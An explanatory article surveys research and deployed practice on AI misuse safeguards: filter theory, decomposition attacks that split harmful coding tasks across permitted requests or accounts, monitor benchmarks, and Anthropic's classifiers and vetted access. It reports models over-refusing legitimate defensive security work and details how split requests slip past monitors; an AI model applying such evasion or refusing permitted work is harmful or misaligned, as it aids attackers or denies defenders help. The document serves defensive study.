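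Very strict rules don't remove the problem unless they make the model nearly useless. If the filter allows two different answers to a request, each answer can carry one bit, so eight answers can identify one function among 256. With enough answers, a user could in principle recover any text. This extreme case assumes that the model reliably follows unusual instructions and that nothing blocks the requests themselves.

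Taken alone, the argument applies too broadly. A model that will print any letter of the alphabet has supplied all the parts of every secret document, but only someone who already has the document knows which letters to ask for. The parts matter when they tell the user something beyond the structure the user supplied. The 2024 leakage measure correctly gives letters the user chose a score of zero, because they don't change what the user believes.

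This argument shows only that permitted parts can always make up a forbidden whole. It does not establish how often an attacker would gain anything by collecting those parts. Stateful monitors have a better chance of detecting this collection, although a separate theorem shows that those watching many users at once face a trade-off.

### Average errors and determined attackers

The theorems about exact guards and unreadable content are worst-case results. They show that some text defeats the filter, but they set no minimum for its average error rate. Amer and colleagues show that this rate can be very low even when the worst-case result holds. For any pattern of use, some finite collection of texts makes up more than 99.9% of what the model produces, and the same is true for any other percentage below 100. A guard that passed only the permitted texts in this collection would never pass a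 forbidden text and would wrongly block fewer than one answer in a thousand, even though it would block infinitely many permitted texts.

Someone would first have to classify the collection correctly, and no single algorithm can do this for every collection when the policy is undecidable. So the argument shows that a filter can be excellent on average even when no filter can be right in every case, but it doesn't show how to build one.

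For a narrow repair, the distinction between worst case and average hardly matters, because every correct repair reveals the flaw's location to any reader who has the old version. This requires no rare text or clever attacker, and a filter with fewer errors would not prevent it.

For other leaks, a low average error is reassuring only if the people using the model resemble those in the average. Attackers choose their requests, so Amer and colleagues add a calculation for them. Let α be the probability that a given use comes from an attacker, σ the probability that the attacker then gets a forbidden answer past the filter, and λ the least damage that such an answer does. If no use has a negative loss, then

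expected loss per use ≥ α × σ × λ,

whatever the filter's average error may be. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one use in a million comes from an attacker, that attackers succeed half the time, and that each success does at least $10 million of damage. The expected loss is then at least $5 for every use of the model, including all the harmless ones.

For this reason, Amer and colleagues advise against rules that forbid a system from ever producing answers with a certain meaning or effect. They recommend stating a tolerated error rate, along with the assumed pattern of use and kind of attacker. They also want policymakers to count the harm done by blocking, since a security tool might withhold the unfamiliar approach that someone needs to recognize a vulnerability. Their theorem gives no values for these quantities. A company can estimate σ only by having people or models try to get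 forbidden information out of a filtered system and counting how often they succeed.

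## Experiments with harmful tasks split into permitted requests

Researchers have run many experiments with decomposition attacks, which split a harmful task into permitted requests. These attacks are harder to score than jailbreaks because no single answer gives the attacker what they want. In 2023, Glukhov and colleagues argued that permitted answers can be combined into a forbidden one, but they did not show how often real models give useful parts.

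*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) describes an early experiment that combined Claude 3 Opus, a capable model that refused harmful requests, with Llama 2 70B, a weaker model with looser safeguards. Together, the two models produced code containing a deliberate security flaw in 43% of attempts, while neither model alone succeeded in more than about 3%. A developer who tested only Claude 3 Opus would have missed the risk, because that model never had to produce anything harmful.

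### Requests that attackers and ordinary users share

Backup programs and programs that steal documents both need code that compresses a folder of files. If an ordinary developer and a thief ask for that code in the same words, a stateless monitor, which evaluates each request alone, can't block the thief more often than the developer. Better language understanding wouldn't help, because the two requests mean the same thing.

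Suppose an attacker needs *n* pieces, ordinary users also ask for each of them, and the monitor independently blocks any such request with probability *b*. The attacker then gets every piece with probability

(1 − *b*)ⁿ.

If *n* is 4 and the monitor blocks 1% of these requests, the attack succeeds 96.1% of the time. To halve the attacker's chances, the monitor would have to block about 16% of everyone's requests for those pieces.

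The pieces of a harmful task may look slightly different from ordinary requests. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) tested how well a detector could use such differences in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*. They took two sets of questions on hazardous subjects, one that leading models refuse and one that they answer, and split the questions into smaller requests. The detector then had to tell the two groups of requests apart. They measured its performance by AUC, the probability that it gives a random request from the refused set a higher score than a random request from the answered set. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect detector 1.

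Llama Guard 3, a small safety classifier from Meta, scored 0.60 on the split requests and 0.71 on jailbreaks. Training it on examples of the same attacks raised the scores to 0.76 and 0.89. The split requests therefore contained some warning signs, but fewer than the jailbreaks did, and the classifier still scored lower on them after training.

### Monitors that see a whole task

A stateful monitor, which judges a request together with earlier ones, can do much better than one that judges each request alone, provided it receives every request that belongs to a task. In October 2026, *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi) compared the two approaches on about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents at work, including harmful tasks that a user split up and harmless tasks split in a similar way.

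One monitor checked only the agent's current message. A sequential monitor, based on a 2025 design by Chen and colleagues, checked the whole conversation so far for tasks that were harmful in combination. When each monitor was allowed to flag at most 10% of harmless conversations, the single-message monitor detected 78.4% of the split tasks and the sequential monitor detected 95.6%.

A 10% cap is very loose for a public service, since it permits 100,000 wrongful flags in every million harmless conversations. The sequential monitor's flags were also badly timed. Pramod and colleagues defined a window from the agent's first harmful step to the point where the harmful goal is complete. Even at the threshold that gave the best timing, the sequential monitor's first flag fell inside this window in only 16.6% of harmful conversations, compared with 49.5% for the best monitor. Most mistimed flags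 came too early, often on preparatory steps that did no direct harm. An early flag still stops the attack, but it suggests the monitor might also interrupt honest users who take the same preparatory steps.

The benchmark is also synthetic. A single model, Google's Gemma 4, wrote all the agents' messages and simulated the results of their actions, so real conversations may be harder to judge.

An attacker can also spread a task over several conversations, so some monitors keep a history for each user. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues built one that stored up to 30 of a user's most suspicious requests, chosen from histories of 10 to 400 requests, and had a model judge them together. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, the AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.86. With the smaller, specially trained Llama Guard, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79, so the benefit of a longer history depends on how well the judge can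 reason about that history.

*Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) describes a monitor that keeps an inventory of what each user has received. Experts first list the components that each kind of attack requires. After every session, a model checks which of these components appeared in the answers and adds them to the user's inventory. The monitor flags the user once the inventory covers a set share of the components for any one kind of attack. Harmless sessions usually add nothing to the inventory, so they don't hide what is already there.

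In a test with 336 scenarios, a monitor that judged each session separately caught 44.6% of attacks, while Magnet caught 75.0%. Isak and Dressman report precision, the share of flags that were correct, instead of a false-positive rate. Precision was 96.2% for the session-by-session monitor and, based on its other scores, about 95% for Magnet. If half the scenarios were attacks, the false-positive rates were roughly 2% and 4%.

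Magnet's precision would be far lower in real traffic, where attackers are rare. If one user in 1,000 were an attacker and the error rates stayed the same, Magnet would flag almost 50 harmless users for every attacker it caught. Magnet also detects only attacks whose components experts have already listed, and the researchers tested only two kinds of harm.

Giving a monitor more history doesn't always improve detection. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) tested a monitor that received the complete log. Its detections fell by roughly half when attacks were spread across sessions instead of diluted with ordinary content, even though the log fit well within the amount of text the model could read. A monitor that kept only the 50 most suspicious fragments had a smaller drop. Isak and Dressman tested a similar method that kept 20 messages and caught 72.0% of attacks, nearly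 as many as Magnet.

### Linking requests across accounts

A per-user history works only if the service can tell which requests come from the same person. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues assume that the service can trace all of a user's requests to that user, and Isak and Dressman assume that each attacker uses only one user ID.

If a service fails to link one person's accounts, each account's history contains only part of the attack. If it links accounts that belong to different people, their unrelated requests may together look like a harmful task. This could happen in a large office where everyone connects through the same internet address. Isak and Dressman suggest linking accounts by payment details, device characteristics or internet addresses, but they leave testing these signals to future work.

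A service can instead group requests by content, without determining who sent them. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) built such a monitor in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*. A standard monitor first scores each request for suspicion. A second program then converts the request and its context into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The system compares this embedding with the centers of existing clusters and either adds the request to the nearest cluster or starts a new one. When a cluster has collected enough suspicious material from different accounts, the system uses a language model to examine the most suspicious items together and classify whether they belong to an attack.

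Comparing a request with cluster centers takes much less computation than comparing it with every earlier conversation. The language model had to review only a few requests, so about 99% went through with negligible extra delay.

The researchers hid attacks in harmless coding and web-chat traffic. They counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests, and a harmless conversation as a false positive if the monitor refused anything in it.

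| Harmless traffic per unit of attack traffic | Monitor | Attacks caught | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Clustering | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Clustering | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Standard | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Clustering | 85.0% | 4.30% |

At the same error rate, clustering caught more attacks than the standard monitor, and at the same detection rate it interrupted about half as many harmless conversations. Its advantage narrowed as the researchers added more harmless traffic, and a large public service would have a far higher proportion of harmless traffic than this test did. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues say their monitor helps with these attacks but doesn't solve the problem.

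In *TwinGate*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) tested an even harder case, in which the service has no reliable account information. They trained one model to place requests that serve the same harmful goal close together, even when the requests concern different subjects. A second model, not trained for this purpose, helps avoid flagging people just because they ask about the same subject. The system detected more than 76% of harmful goals, with a false-positive rate below 0.2%.

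These results are encouraging, but neither test deliberately included harmless requests for the same things the attackers needed. A monitor could therefore do well by recognizing what an attack usually involves, even if it couldn't tell an attacker from an ordinary user with the same needs.

### A test with matched harmless requests

Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) designed a test around this difficulty in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*. The paper's lead author also led the work on TwinGate.

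In one thought experiment, three accounts each ask for one of the three pieces of a harmful task. In the first version, the accounts belong to one person, who combines the answers. In the second, they belong to three strangers, who each use one answer for something harmless. The service receives the same requests from the same accounts in the same order, so a monitor that relies only on this record makes the same decisions in both versions. It can't stop the attacker without also blocking at least one of the strangers.

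Checking the answers doesn't help, because the model would give the same answers in both versions. An output filter can check whether an answer is dangerous on its own, but it has no information about who will combine that answer with others.

Sun and colleagues built 91 harmful programming tasks that met three conditions: the AI service refused the whole task, the attacker's own model couldn't complete it alone, and the service would answer each piece when asked for it separately. Together, the tasks require 365 *operations*, units of functionality that the researchers could check with automatic tests.

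The researchers then collected 11,393 requests, each for one of the same operations in a harmless context, and ran the resulting code to confirm that it did the same job. For each operation, they repeatedly changed which request supplied the attacker's answer while keeping the text, accounts and order fixed. A monitor therefore couldn't succeed just by recognizing an attacker's writing style.

The researchers allowed a monitor to wrongly block at most 1% of the matched harmless requests and at most 0.5% of ordinary, unrelated requests. They tested ten policies: one with no defense, eight that a service could build, and one given perfect information about which operation each request provided. The table gives the results for 20 families of related tasks reserved for the final test, with one attempt per operation.

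| Policy | Attacks that succeeded | Matched harmless requests blocked | Within both limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 100% | 0% | Yes |
| Classifier based on word patterns | 94.61% | 1.32% | No |
| Granite Guardian, a safety classifier that reads one request | 100% | 0% | Yes |
| TwinGate | 100% | 0% | Yes |
| Clustering, adapted from Brown, Bhargav and colleagues | 100% | 0% | Yes |
| Running summary of related requests | 97.64% | 0.64% | Yes |
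| Model with descriptions of the harmful tasks | 94.44% | 1.38% | No |
| Neutral record of what users asked for, judged separately | 100% | 0% | Yes |
| Matching requests to a list of known operations | 93.88% | 1.42% | No |
| Perfect information about operations, with all users pooled | 0% | 22.34% | No |

The best policy within both limits stopped only about one attack in 42. The researchers had set every threshold in advance to stay within the limits, and TwinGate and clustering blocked nothing because no request reached their thresholds. The adapted version of TwinGate also read only the first few percent of each request. Sun and colleagues fixed this, but the corrected version still blocked nothing within the limits.

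The policies did no better on 11 further task families that none of them had encountered. The policies that stayed within both limits let at least 99% of attacks through. The running summary stopped almost every attack on these families, but it also blocked 64.73% of the matched harmless requests. Badly chosen thresholds explain only part of these poor results. When the researchers picked the best threshold for these families in hindsight, 96.29% of attacks still succeeded at the 1% limit.

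Five of the monitors' eight scoring methods separated requests for the 365 operations from ordinary traffic with an AUC of about 0.97 or higher. But no method could reliably separate the original attack requests from the matched harmless ones after the researchers deleted added text that appeared only in the harmless requests. Every method then scored close to 0.5, no better than guessing. Before the deletion, all the harmless requests began with the same 162 characters, so several methods seemed able to separate the two groups, and the word-pattern classifier did so almost perfectly.

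Sun and colleagues also simulated a monitor that had information real services lack about which answers would end up with the same person. The monitor stopped every attack and blocked no harmless requests.

### The cost of stopping split tasks

The researchers also proved how well the best possible monitor could do if the attacker attempted each operation once. This monitor has the full history of requests, perfect information about what each request provides, and unlimited computing power, but it still can't distinguish the attacker's request from harmless requests for the same operation.

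Stopping a task requires withholding at least one of its operations. To be sure of that, the monitor has to block everyone who asks for the operation, so the cheapest choice is the one that the fewest harmless users want. Let *D* be the number of harmless requests for the cheapest operation in each task, added up over all tasks. Let *B* be the average number of matched harmless requests that the monitor blocks during one attack campaign. Then

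minimum attack success = max(0, 1 − *B*/*D*).

A monitor can reach this minimum by making one random choice per campaign. With probability *B*/*D*, it blocks, for all users, the operation in each task that uses the least of its blocking budget. Otherwise it blocks nothing. No monitor can do better, because lowering the attacker's chance of completing a task by any fraction uses at least that fraction of the budget needed to always block that operation. The formula assumes that no two tasks share an operation, and it gives the attacker's success rate on the task the monitor protects least.

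Suppose there is one harmless request for each of the 365 operations. The operation with the fewest harmless requests in each task then has one, so *D* is 91. Stopping every task means blocking 91 of the 365 harmless requests, or 24.93%. The share is about a quarter because each task has about four operations and the monitor has to block one of them.

With a limit of 1%, the monitor can block only 3.65 harmless requests on average, so attack success is at least 1 − 3.65/91, or 96.0%. The stateless monitor that randomly blocked 1% of requests for four pieces had almost the same rate, 96.1%. In this situation, the ideal monitor's history and perfect understanding barely reduce attack success.

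In the full set of 11,393 harmless requests, some operations have more matches than others, and *D* is 1,998. Stopping every task requires blocking 17.54% of the matched harmless requests. At the 1% limit, the formula gives a minimum attack success rate of 94.3%.

A company might instead stop only the tasks that it can stop while blocking the fewest harmless requests. Stopping a quarter of the tasks would mean blocking 2.23% of the matched harmless requests, and stopping half would mean blocking 5.76%. Even 2.23% is more than twice the limit, and nothing would stop the remaining tasks.

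Stopping several harmful tasks requires blocking somewhat fewer harmless requests when the tasks need the same operation, since blocking it disrupts all of them. With 80% of operations shared, the share of harmless requests blocked to stop every task would drop from 17.54% to 13.41%. In practice, a monitor blocks more harmless requests because it must decide as requests arrive. In one comparison, the policy with perfect information about operations blocked 22.35% of the matched harmless requests, while a plan made with the whole record would have needed to block only 17.12%.

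The monitor can block far fewer harmless requests if accounts help it tell attackers from honest users. Suppose harmless requests for an operation keep coming from accounts that the service recognizes, while the attacker uses new ones. The monitor can then block only the new accounts, and stopping every first attempt blocks about 0.80% of the matched harmless requests instead of 17.54%. This advantage disappears if many honest users also arrive through new accounts. Repeated attempts weaken all of these defenses, including the ones that work well against a single attempt.

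Sun and colleagues conclude that an effective defense needs either evidence from outside the requests, such as reliable links between accounts, or a substantial barrier to creating new identities. These measures reduce privacy and can exclude legitimate users, and identity checks in deployed programs are contentious for the same reasons.

### Assumptions about tasks and traffic

A company could reasonably choose a limit other than 1% on blocking matched requests. In one of the study's traffic mixes, requests for the 365 operations made up only 0.061% of harmless traffic. The perfect-information policy could stop every attack by blocking about a quarter of them, which is only 0.0155% of all harmless requests, but nearly all the disruption would fall on people whose work requires those operations. In another mix, these requests made up 4.99% of harmless traffic, so the same policy would block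 about 80 times as large a share of harmless requests.

The attack success rates also depend on how the researchers chose the tasks. They started with 500 synthetic programming tasks and used nine of them to develop their method. Of the remaining 491, 262 met their conditions, and the researchers kept the 91 that had at least ten matched harmless requests for every operation. They deliberately excluded any task that a stateless monitor could have stopped. The results therefore describe attacks that had already passed a check of each request, not the share of all harmful tasks that someone could split up this way. Language models wrote the matched harmless requests, which may differ from what real programmers ask for.

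Attacks were much harder to block when more ordinary users had the same needs. On the 11 further families, the running summary let only 39.77% of first attempts through when there was one harmless request for each attack request. When there were nearly 12, every method within both limits let more than 99% through. An operation that almost nobody needs for honest work should therefore be easier to protect than something as common as repairing code.

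Some of the tested defenses may also have been weaker than those a large company could build. Four of the eight used the same small language model as their judge because a larger one would have cost too much to run on so many requests. A better judge would recognize dangerous combinations more reliably, but it couldn't do better than the limit in the formula, which assumes perfect recognition.

The greatest uncertainty is how real users are spread across accounts. Public data don't show which accounts belong to the same person or who combines answers, so Sun and colleagues had to assume patterns, and they generated hundreds at random. To these they applied a rule that blocks requests from new accounts, with the 1% limit on matched requests. The median attack success on a first attempt was 80.24%, but the middle 90% of results ranged from 35.96% to 90.85%. A company with good records of its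 own users might find that attack success on its traffic is closer to the low end.

None of these experiments measured how often people attempt decomposition attacks. Such attacks do happen. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues cite a 2025 report by Anthropic on attackers who split an operation against thirty targets into innocent-looking tasks for Anthropic's coding agent. But one known campaign isn't enough to estimate α, which in Amer and colleagues' calculation is the probability that a given use of a model comes from an attacker.

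## Records of deployed safeguards: wider blocking, vetted users and restricted products

Companies that run public AI models have data that outside researchers can only make assumptions about, such as what real users ask for and how often a safeguard interrupts them. Since June 2026, Anthropic has published a series of such figures for its Fable models. Anthropic measured nearly all of them itself, and most compare one version with another without giving the number of interruptions that remain.

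### Four categories and a safety margin

When Fable 5 returned in July 2026, Anthropic published a detailed list of what its cyber classifiers should and shouldn't block. The list sorts activities into four categories, based largely on how much they help attackers compared with defenders.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, writing malware, evading antivirus software | Block everything |
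| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, developing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't easily find | Block until Anthropic can limit access to people it trusts |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign use | Debugging, secure coding, fixing simple or already identified flaws, taking malware apart to study it | Allow; any block is probably a mistake |

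Anthropic blocks some activities that have honest uses. Defenders regularly practice evading antivirus software, but Anthropic blocks this because attackers often do it in real attacks and it can cause great harm. Penetration testing, in which people attack a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses, is ordinary security work, but Anthropic blocks it on Fable 5 because it deliberately imitates a real attack.

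Because of the safety margin, a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. Anthropic made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. Much of the low-risk category falls inside it, so the company blocks a large fraction of requests that it doesn't consider very worrying.

Tests at launch suggest that these safeguards made Fable 5 much harder to misuse for hacking. SC Media describes an internal test in which an automated attacker had 400 turns to complete an offensive task and could go back and retry after a block. It succeeded 5.4% of the time against Fable 5 and 56.6% against Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic called the tasks mostly simple and said it had seen no successful jailbreak on more realistic ones. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Fable 5 also complied with none of the harmful single requests that an outside partner tested using 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques.

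These tests measured requests for forbidden work, so they don't show how much an allowed request, such as a code repair, might reveal.

Anthropic says its filter for Fable 5.1 uses a probe, a small detector that reads the model's internal activity to pick out traffic related to security. A separate language model then examines that traffic and decides whether to block the conversation, taking the probe's result into account. Reading internal activity may help catch disguised requests, but it doesn't help identify who is asking.

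### Repairs that the categories don't settle

Anthropic's list does not cover the overlap between repairing code and finding flaws in it. A user who pastes in a program and asks the model to fix it may be asking for both, and the right category depends on what the code contains.

| Flaw in the code | Category for finding it | Category for fixing it |
|---|---|---|
| The user has already identified it | No search needed | Benign |
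| Nobody has identified it, but other models could | Low-risk dual use | Benign if the flaw is simple |
| Nobody has identified it, and other models would miss it | High-risk dual use | Not listed |

A user may send the same request whether the flaw is easy or hard to find, and may not know that the program has a flaw. A classifier that reads only the request and the code would itself have to find the flaw to choose the category. A classifier that also reads the repair would still have to judge whether other companies' models could have found the same flaw.

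With the fallback, nobody has to decide how hard a particular flaw was to find, because flagged requests go to Opus 4.8 and the user learns only about flaws that Opus 4.8 can find. On Anthropic's cyber tests, which consistently triggered the classifiers, Fable 5.1 therefore performed almost exactly like Opus 4.8. But the hardest flaws in an honest maintainer's program may go unfixed. The fallback also does nothing when a request looks like ordinary programming and the classifiers don't flag it.

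Anthropic has since adopted a rule that treats source code and compiled programs differently, which is easier to apply because a classifier can usually tell them apart by looking at the file. Opus 5, released on July 24, let all users look for flaws in source code, as the security company MindFort notes. Fable 5.1 did the same in September but still blocked users from looking for flaws in compiled programs. Anthropic argues that searching compiled programs is more often an offensive technique, because attackers may not have the source.

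The distinction works better for a company's private code than for open-source software such as Linux or Firefox, whose source code an attacker can get as easily as a defender can.

When Anthropic made the change, it gave attackers little that they couldn't already get from Opus 5. In an internal test on open-source programs, Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 with fewer safeguards, found a flaw in 78.7% of trials, and Opus 5 found one in 79.4%. The difference had grown by November. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published flaws, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5. According to Anthropic, an unnamed security firm found that every other leading model it tested had missed one in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos found.

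Those missed bugs fit the July definition of high-risk flaw finding. Fable 5.2 uses the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, and Anthropic announced the September permission without an exception for hard-to-find flaws. If the permission still applies, any Fable 5.2 user can search open-source code for flaws that Anthropic originally meant to keep from the public.

### Fewer interruptions since the launch

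Anthropic reported at launch that fallbacks occurred in less than 5% of sessions. That average could hide a much higher rate for one profession. If security workers accounted for 4% of sessions and all of those sessions fell back, the overall rate could still be below 5%.

A French article from June, *Les chercheurs en cybersécurité sont mécontents des mesures de sécurité*, described security researchers' complaints that simple tasks such as analyzing code set off the filters. After Anthropic added a classifier to block the technique in Amazon's report, Moussouris objected in Luta Security's article that routine coding and debugging are the daily work of defense. She argued that slowing this work gives an advantage to attackers, who can use foreign models or models that anyone can download and run.

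Anthropic blocked almost all biology requests when it launched Fable 5, because developing a more precise classifier first would have delayed the launch by weeks or months. With advice from experts, it then rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in more detail, and retrained it. Anthropic has reported large reductions in blocking since then.

| Date in 2026 | Comparison | Reduction reported by Anthropic |
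|---|---|---|
| August | Fable 5 with its new biology classifier, against Fable 5 at launch | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks |
| September | Fable 5.1 against Fable 5 | About 60% fewer cyber interventions per session in Claude Code, its programming tool |
| November | Fable 5.2 against Fable 5.1 | About 55% fewer blocks overall, with 60% fewer in cyber and 40% fewer in biology |

Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* attributes part of the September improvement to a rule change that let users look for flaws. Allowing previously blocked requests reduces interruptions even if the classifier is no better at telling attackers from defenders. Anthropic didn't say how much of the 60% came from the new permission and how much from better detection.

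Anthropic's descriptions of these figures also vary. It calls the September reduction both 60% fewer false positives and 60% fewer interventions. Those are the same only if correct blocks also fell by 60% or were very rare. It first described the 85% figure as a reduction in all biology fallbacks, and later as a reduction in blocks on harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine. Professional biologists gained much less, because requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a less capable model.

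If the successive cyber figures measured the same thing, Fable 5.2 would interrupt security-related work 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% as often as Fable 5 did before September. This is a rough estimate, since the September figure covers one product and the November figure covers three. The November figures also suggest which users Fable 5.1 interrupted most. Let *x* be the share of its blocks that concerned cybersecurity, and suppose that biology accounted for the rest. Then

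0.60*x* + 0.40(1 − *x*) = 0.55,

which gives *x* = 0.75. About three-quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks would therefore have been in cybersecurity, though the estimate is sensitive to rounding.

Anthropic says that Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as those of Fable 5.1. A drop in blocking can't confirm this, because a weaker classifier would also block less. For example, Claude Sonnet 5's safeguards interrupted less defensive coding than Fable 5.1's did, but they missed some of the forbidden searches in compiled programs that Fable 5.1's caught. In a separate comparison of responses to cyber requests, Anthropic also found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but refused more legitimate ones too.

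Even counting false positives requires judging purpose from text. To measure how often Fable 5.1 blocked defensive coding, Anthropic sampled security-related traffic from two older models and had a language model decide which sessions were purely defensive. If an attacker's session looked defensive, blocking it would have counted as a false positive.

### A test with known defenders

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) avoided this uncertainty by using requests from people who all had permission to defend the systems involved. The researchers, who work at the AI data company Scale AI, analyzed 2,390 single-turn conversations from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams protect live computer systems from professional attackers.

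The study covered three models from 2024: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers used software to search the answers for phrases typical of refusals. Besides flat refusals, they counted polite deflections and advice too vague to act on.

The models refused 291 requests, or 12.2%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 6.6%. The models refused 43.8% of requests to harden systems (change their settings to make attacks more difficult), 34.3% of requests to analyze malware, and no requests to analyze logs (records of computer activity).

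The AI models refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of other requests. But keywords alone didn't explain the refusals. A statistical model that used the overall meaning of a request predicted refusals with an AUC of 0.827, while one that used only attack-related words and claims of authorization scored 0.572, not much better than guessing. Refusals seemed to depend on how closely a request resembled harmful content, and legitimate security work often resembles it.

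Telling a model that the work was authorized didn't reduce refusals. Models refused 21.8% of requests that claimed authorization and 11.6% of those that didn't. The claims themselves probably contributed to this difference, because the rate fell to 13.7% when the researchers removed them and kept the tasks the same. People may also mention authorization when their requests are more sensitive, which could explain part of the difference.

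The study's most dramatic figure is much less reliable. Campbell and colleagues report a 50% refusal rate for requests that contained both an attack-related word and a claim of authorization. Judging from their other percentages, only about ten requests contained both, so one or two different answers would have changed the rate considerably.

The refusal rates don't show how often current safeguards block defenders, because the study used old models and didn't test the classifiers that now block many requests. Its finding about authorization is still useful, because a model that distrusts claims of authorization frustrates honest users, but one that accepts them is easy to deceive. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepted unverifiable claims of authorization somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did, and treated this as a weakness.

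Campbell and colleagues recommend that models give more weight to intent and the wider conversation, which could prevent refusals caused by a single alarming word. When an attacker and a defender write the same conversation, a company still needs evidence from outside it to tell them apart.

### Vetted access

A company can get some of that evidence by checking who its users are. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes a program in which security professionals apply to use models with fewer blocks. Since October, the program has had three tiers, and it includes Mythos 5.1 as well as publicly available models.

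A Korean summary, *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), explains that higher tiers have fewer blocks but stricter checks on identity and security. The Defense Access tier covers work such as responding to attacks and analyzing malware, and individual researchers can apply. Penetration testing requires Red Team Access, which is only for organizations. The third tier is Specialized Access. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber similarly gives verified users fewer restrictions on security work.

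Vetting doesn't stop approved users from getting refused information through substitution, inference or combination. An approved user who asks for a repair learns where the flaw was, as the program intends. Vetting mainly reduces the burden that strict blocking on public models places on professionals, because some of those refused can get help through vetted access. Verified identities also make it easier to link one person's requests, although attackers can still split a task across unverified accounts on the public service.

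Approved users accept closer surveillance in exchange for models without their filters, according to LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA : Anthropic étend son Cyber Verification Program* (2026). By default, Anthropic keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days to monitor safety. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says that eligible program members who already have an agreement that Anthropic won't retain their data can keep that agreement for now. Anthropic is building a system to monitor data stored on a customer's own infrastructure.

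Moussouris predicted that most of the organizations that need help most would never qualify for Mythos. At its release in September, Mythos 5.1 was available only to a group of US organizations. Someone who maintains a small open-source program in their spare time may find applying for access harder than a large security company would, even though many other programs may depend on their code.

Vetting fails if an approved person misuses their access or an attacker steals their account. To make theft harder, Anthropic requires Defense Access users to adopt a phishing-resistant sign-in method by December 15, 2026. They must also stop using API keys, which are codes that let software use an account without a person signing in. These measures don't stop a dishonest employee, and a verified identity doesn't prove that someone has permission to test a particular system.

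### Products that return only findings or patches

A company can instead let people use a model's results without letting them direct the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) applies this idea to Claude Security, a product for business customers, and to other security companies' tools. It argues that direct access poses the greatest risk because a malicious user can try to steer the model toward harmful work. A user who receives only a patch or an alert has much less control.

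In Claude Security, a customer selects code and the model scans it for flaws. For each flaw, the customer receives its type, a severity rating, a measure of the model's confidence and a suggested fix. They can make the repair with their usual model, and a person has to approve the fix. The customer can't ask the scanning model to turn a finding into an exploit.

This restriction prevents one kind of combination, in which a user gets a finding from the most capable model and then asks the same model for the next step of an attack. It doesn't prevent substitution, because the report, or even a patch alone, still discloses the flaw to the customer. The protection therefore depends on who owns the code and on customers not being able to use the model directly.

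Anthropic says Claude Security scans code the customer owns. If the customer wrote all of it and runs it only on their own machines, the scan reports flaws to the person best placed to defend against them. Ownership is less clear in practice, because companies build much of their software from open-source components that others also use. A scan of a company's own product may therefore reveal a flaw in thousands of other products. A dishonest customer could also submit someone else's open-source program as their own, unless the service checks where the code came from.

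Withholding direct use of a model gives less protection as other models improve, because someone who has a finding can take it to another model and ask for an exploit. In a test where Anthropic supplied known crashes in Firefox and turned off the safeguards, Mythos 5.1 produced a working exploit in 98.0% of trials and Opus 5 in 52.4%. The public version of Opus 5 has safeguards against this, but a similarly capable model that anyone could download and modify might not.

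The burden is fairly small for customers who only need to repair their own code, but greater for people who need to ask follow-up questions or test whether an attacker could use a flaw. The suggested fix may also be wrong. The security company Endor Labs tested whether Fable 5 could repair flaws in real code while keeping the code working. The model scored 59.8% for working code but 19.0% for security. Endor Labs sells security products, and its test didn't cover Claude Security, but the result gives customers a reason to check each patch before relying on it.

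For open-source software, a company can send its findings to the maintainers. In October, Anthropic (2026) began offering free, regular scans by its strongest models to projects that opt in. The scans address the risk that a stranger will learn about a flaw before the maintainers do, though volunteers still have to find time to check the reports and publish fixes.

### Limits on what agents may do

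Whoever runs an AI agent can also restrict its actions. They can require it to ask before deleting files or contacting another machine, or confine it to a sandbox, an environment separated from other systems. These controls can reliably block listed actions even when a text filter can't predict every effect of a program.

Requiring users to approve an agent's actions or restricting its tools helps when the agent would carry out an attack itself on a machine that the company supervises, including an attack made up of several harmless-looking steps. These limits don't prevent a person from using a leaked flaw elsewhere, and they mainly burden people who use agents for honest work.

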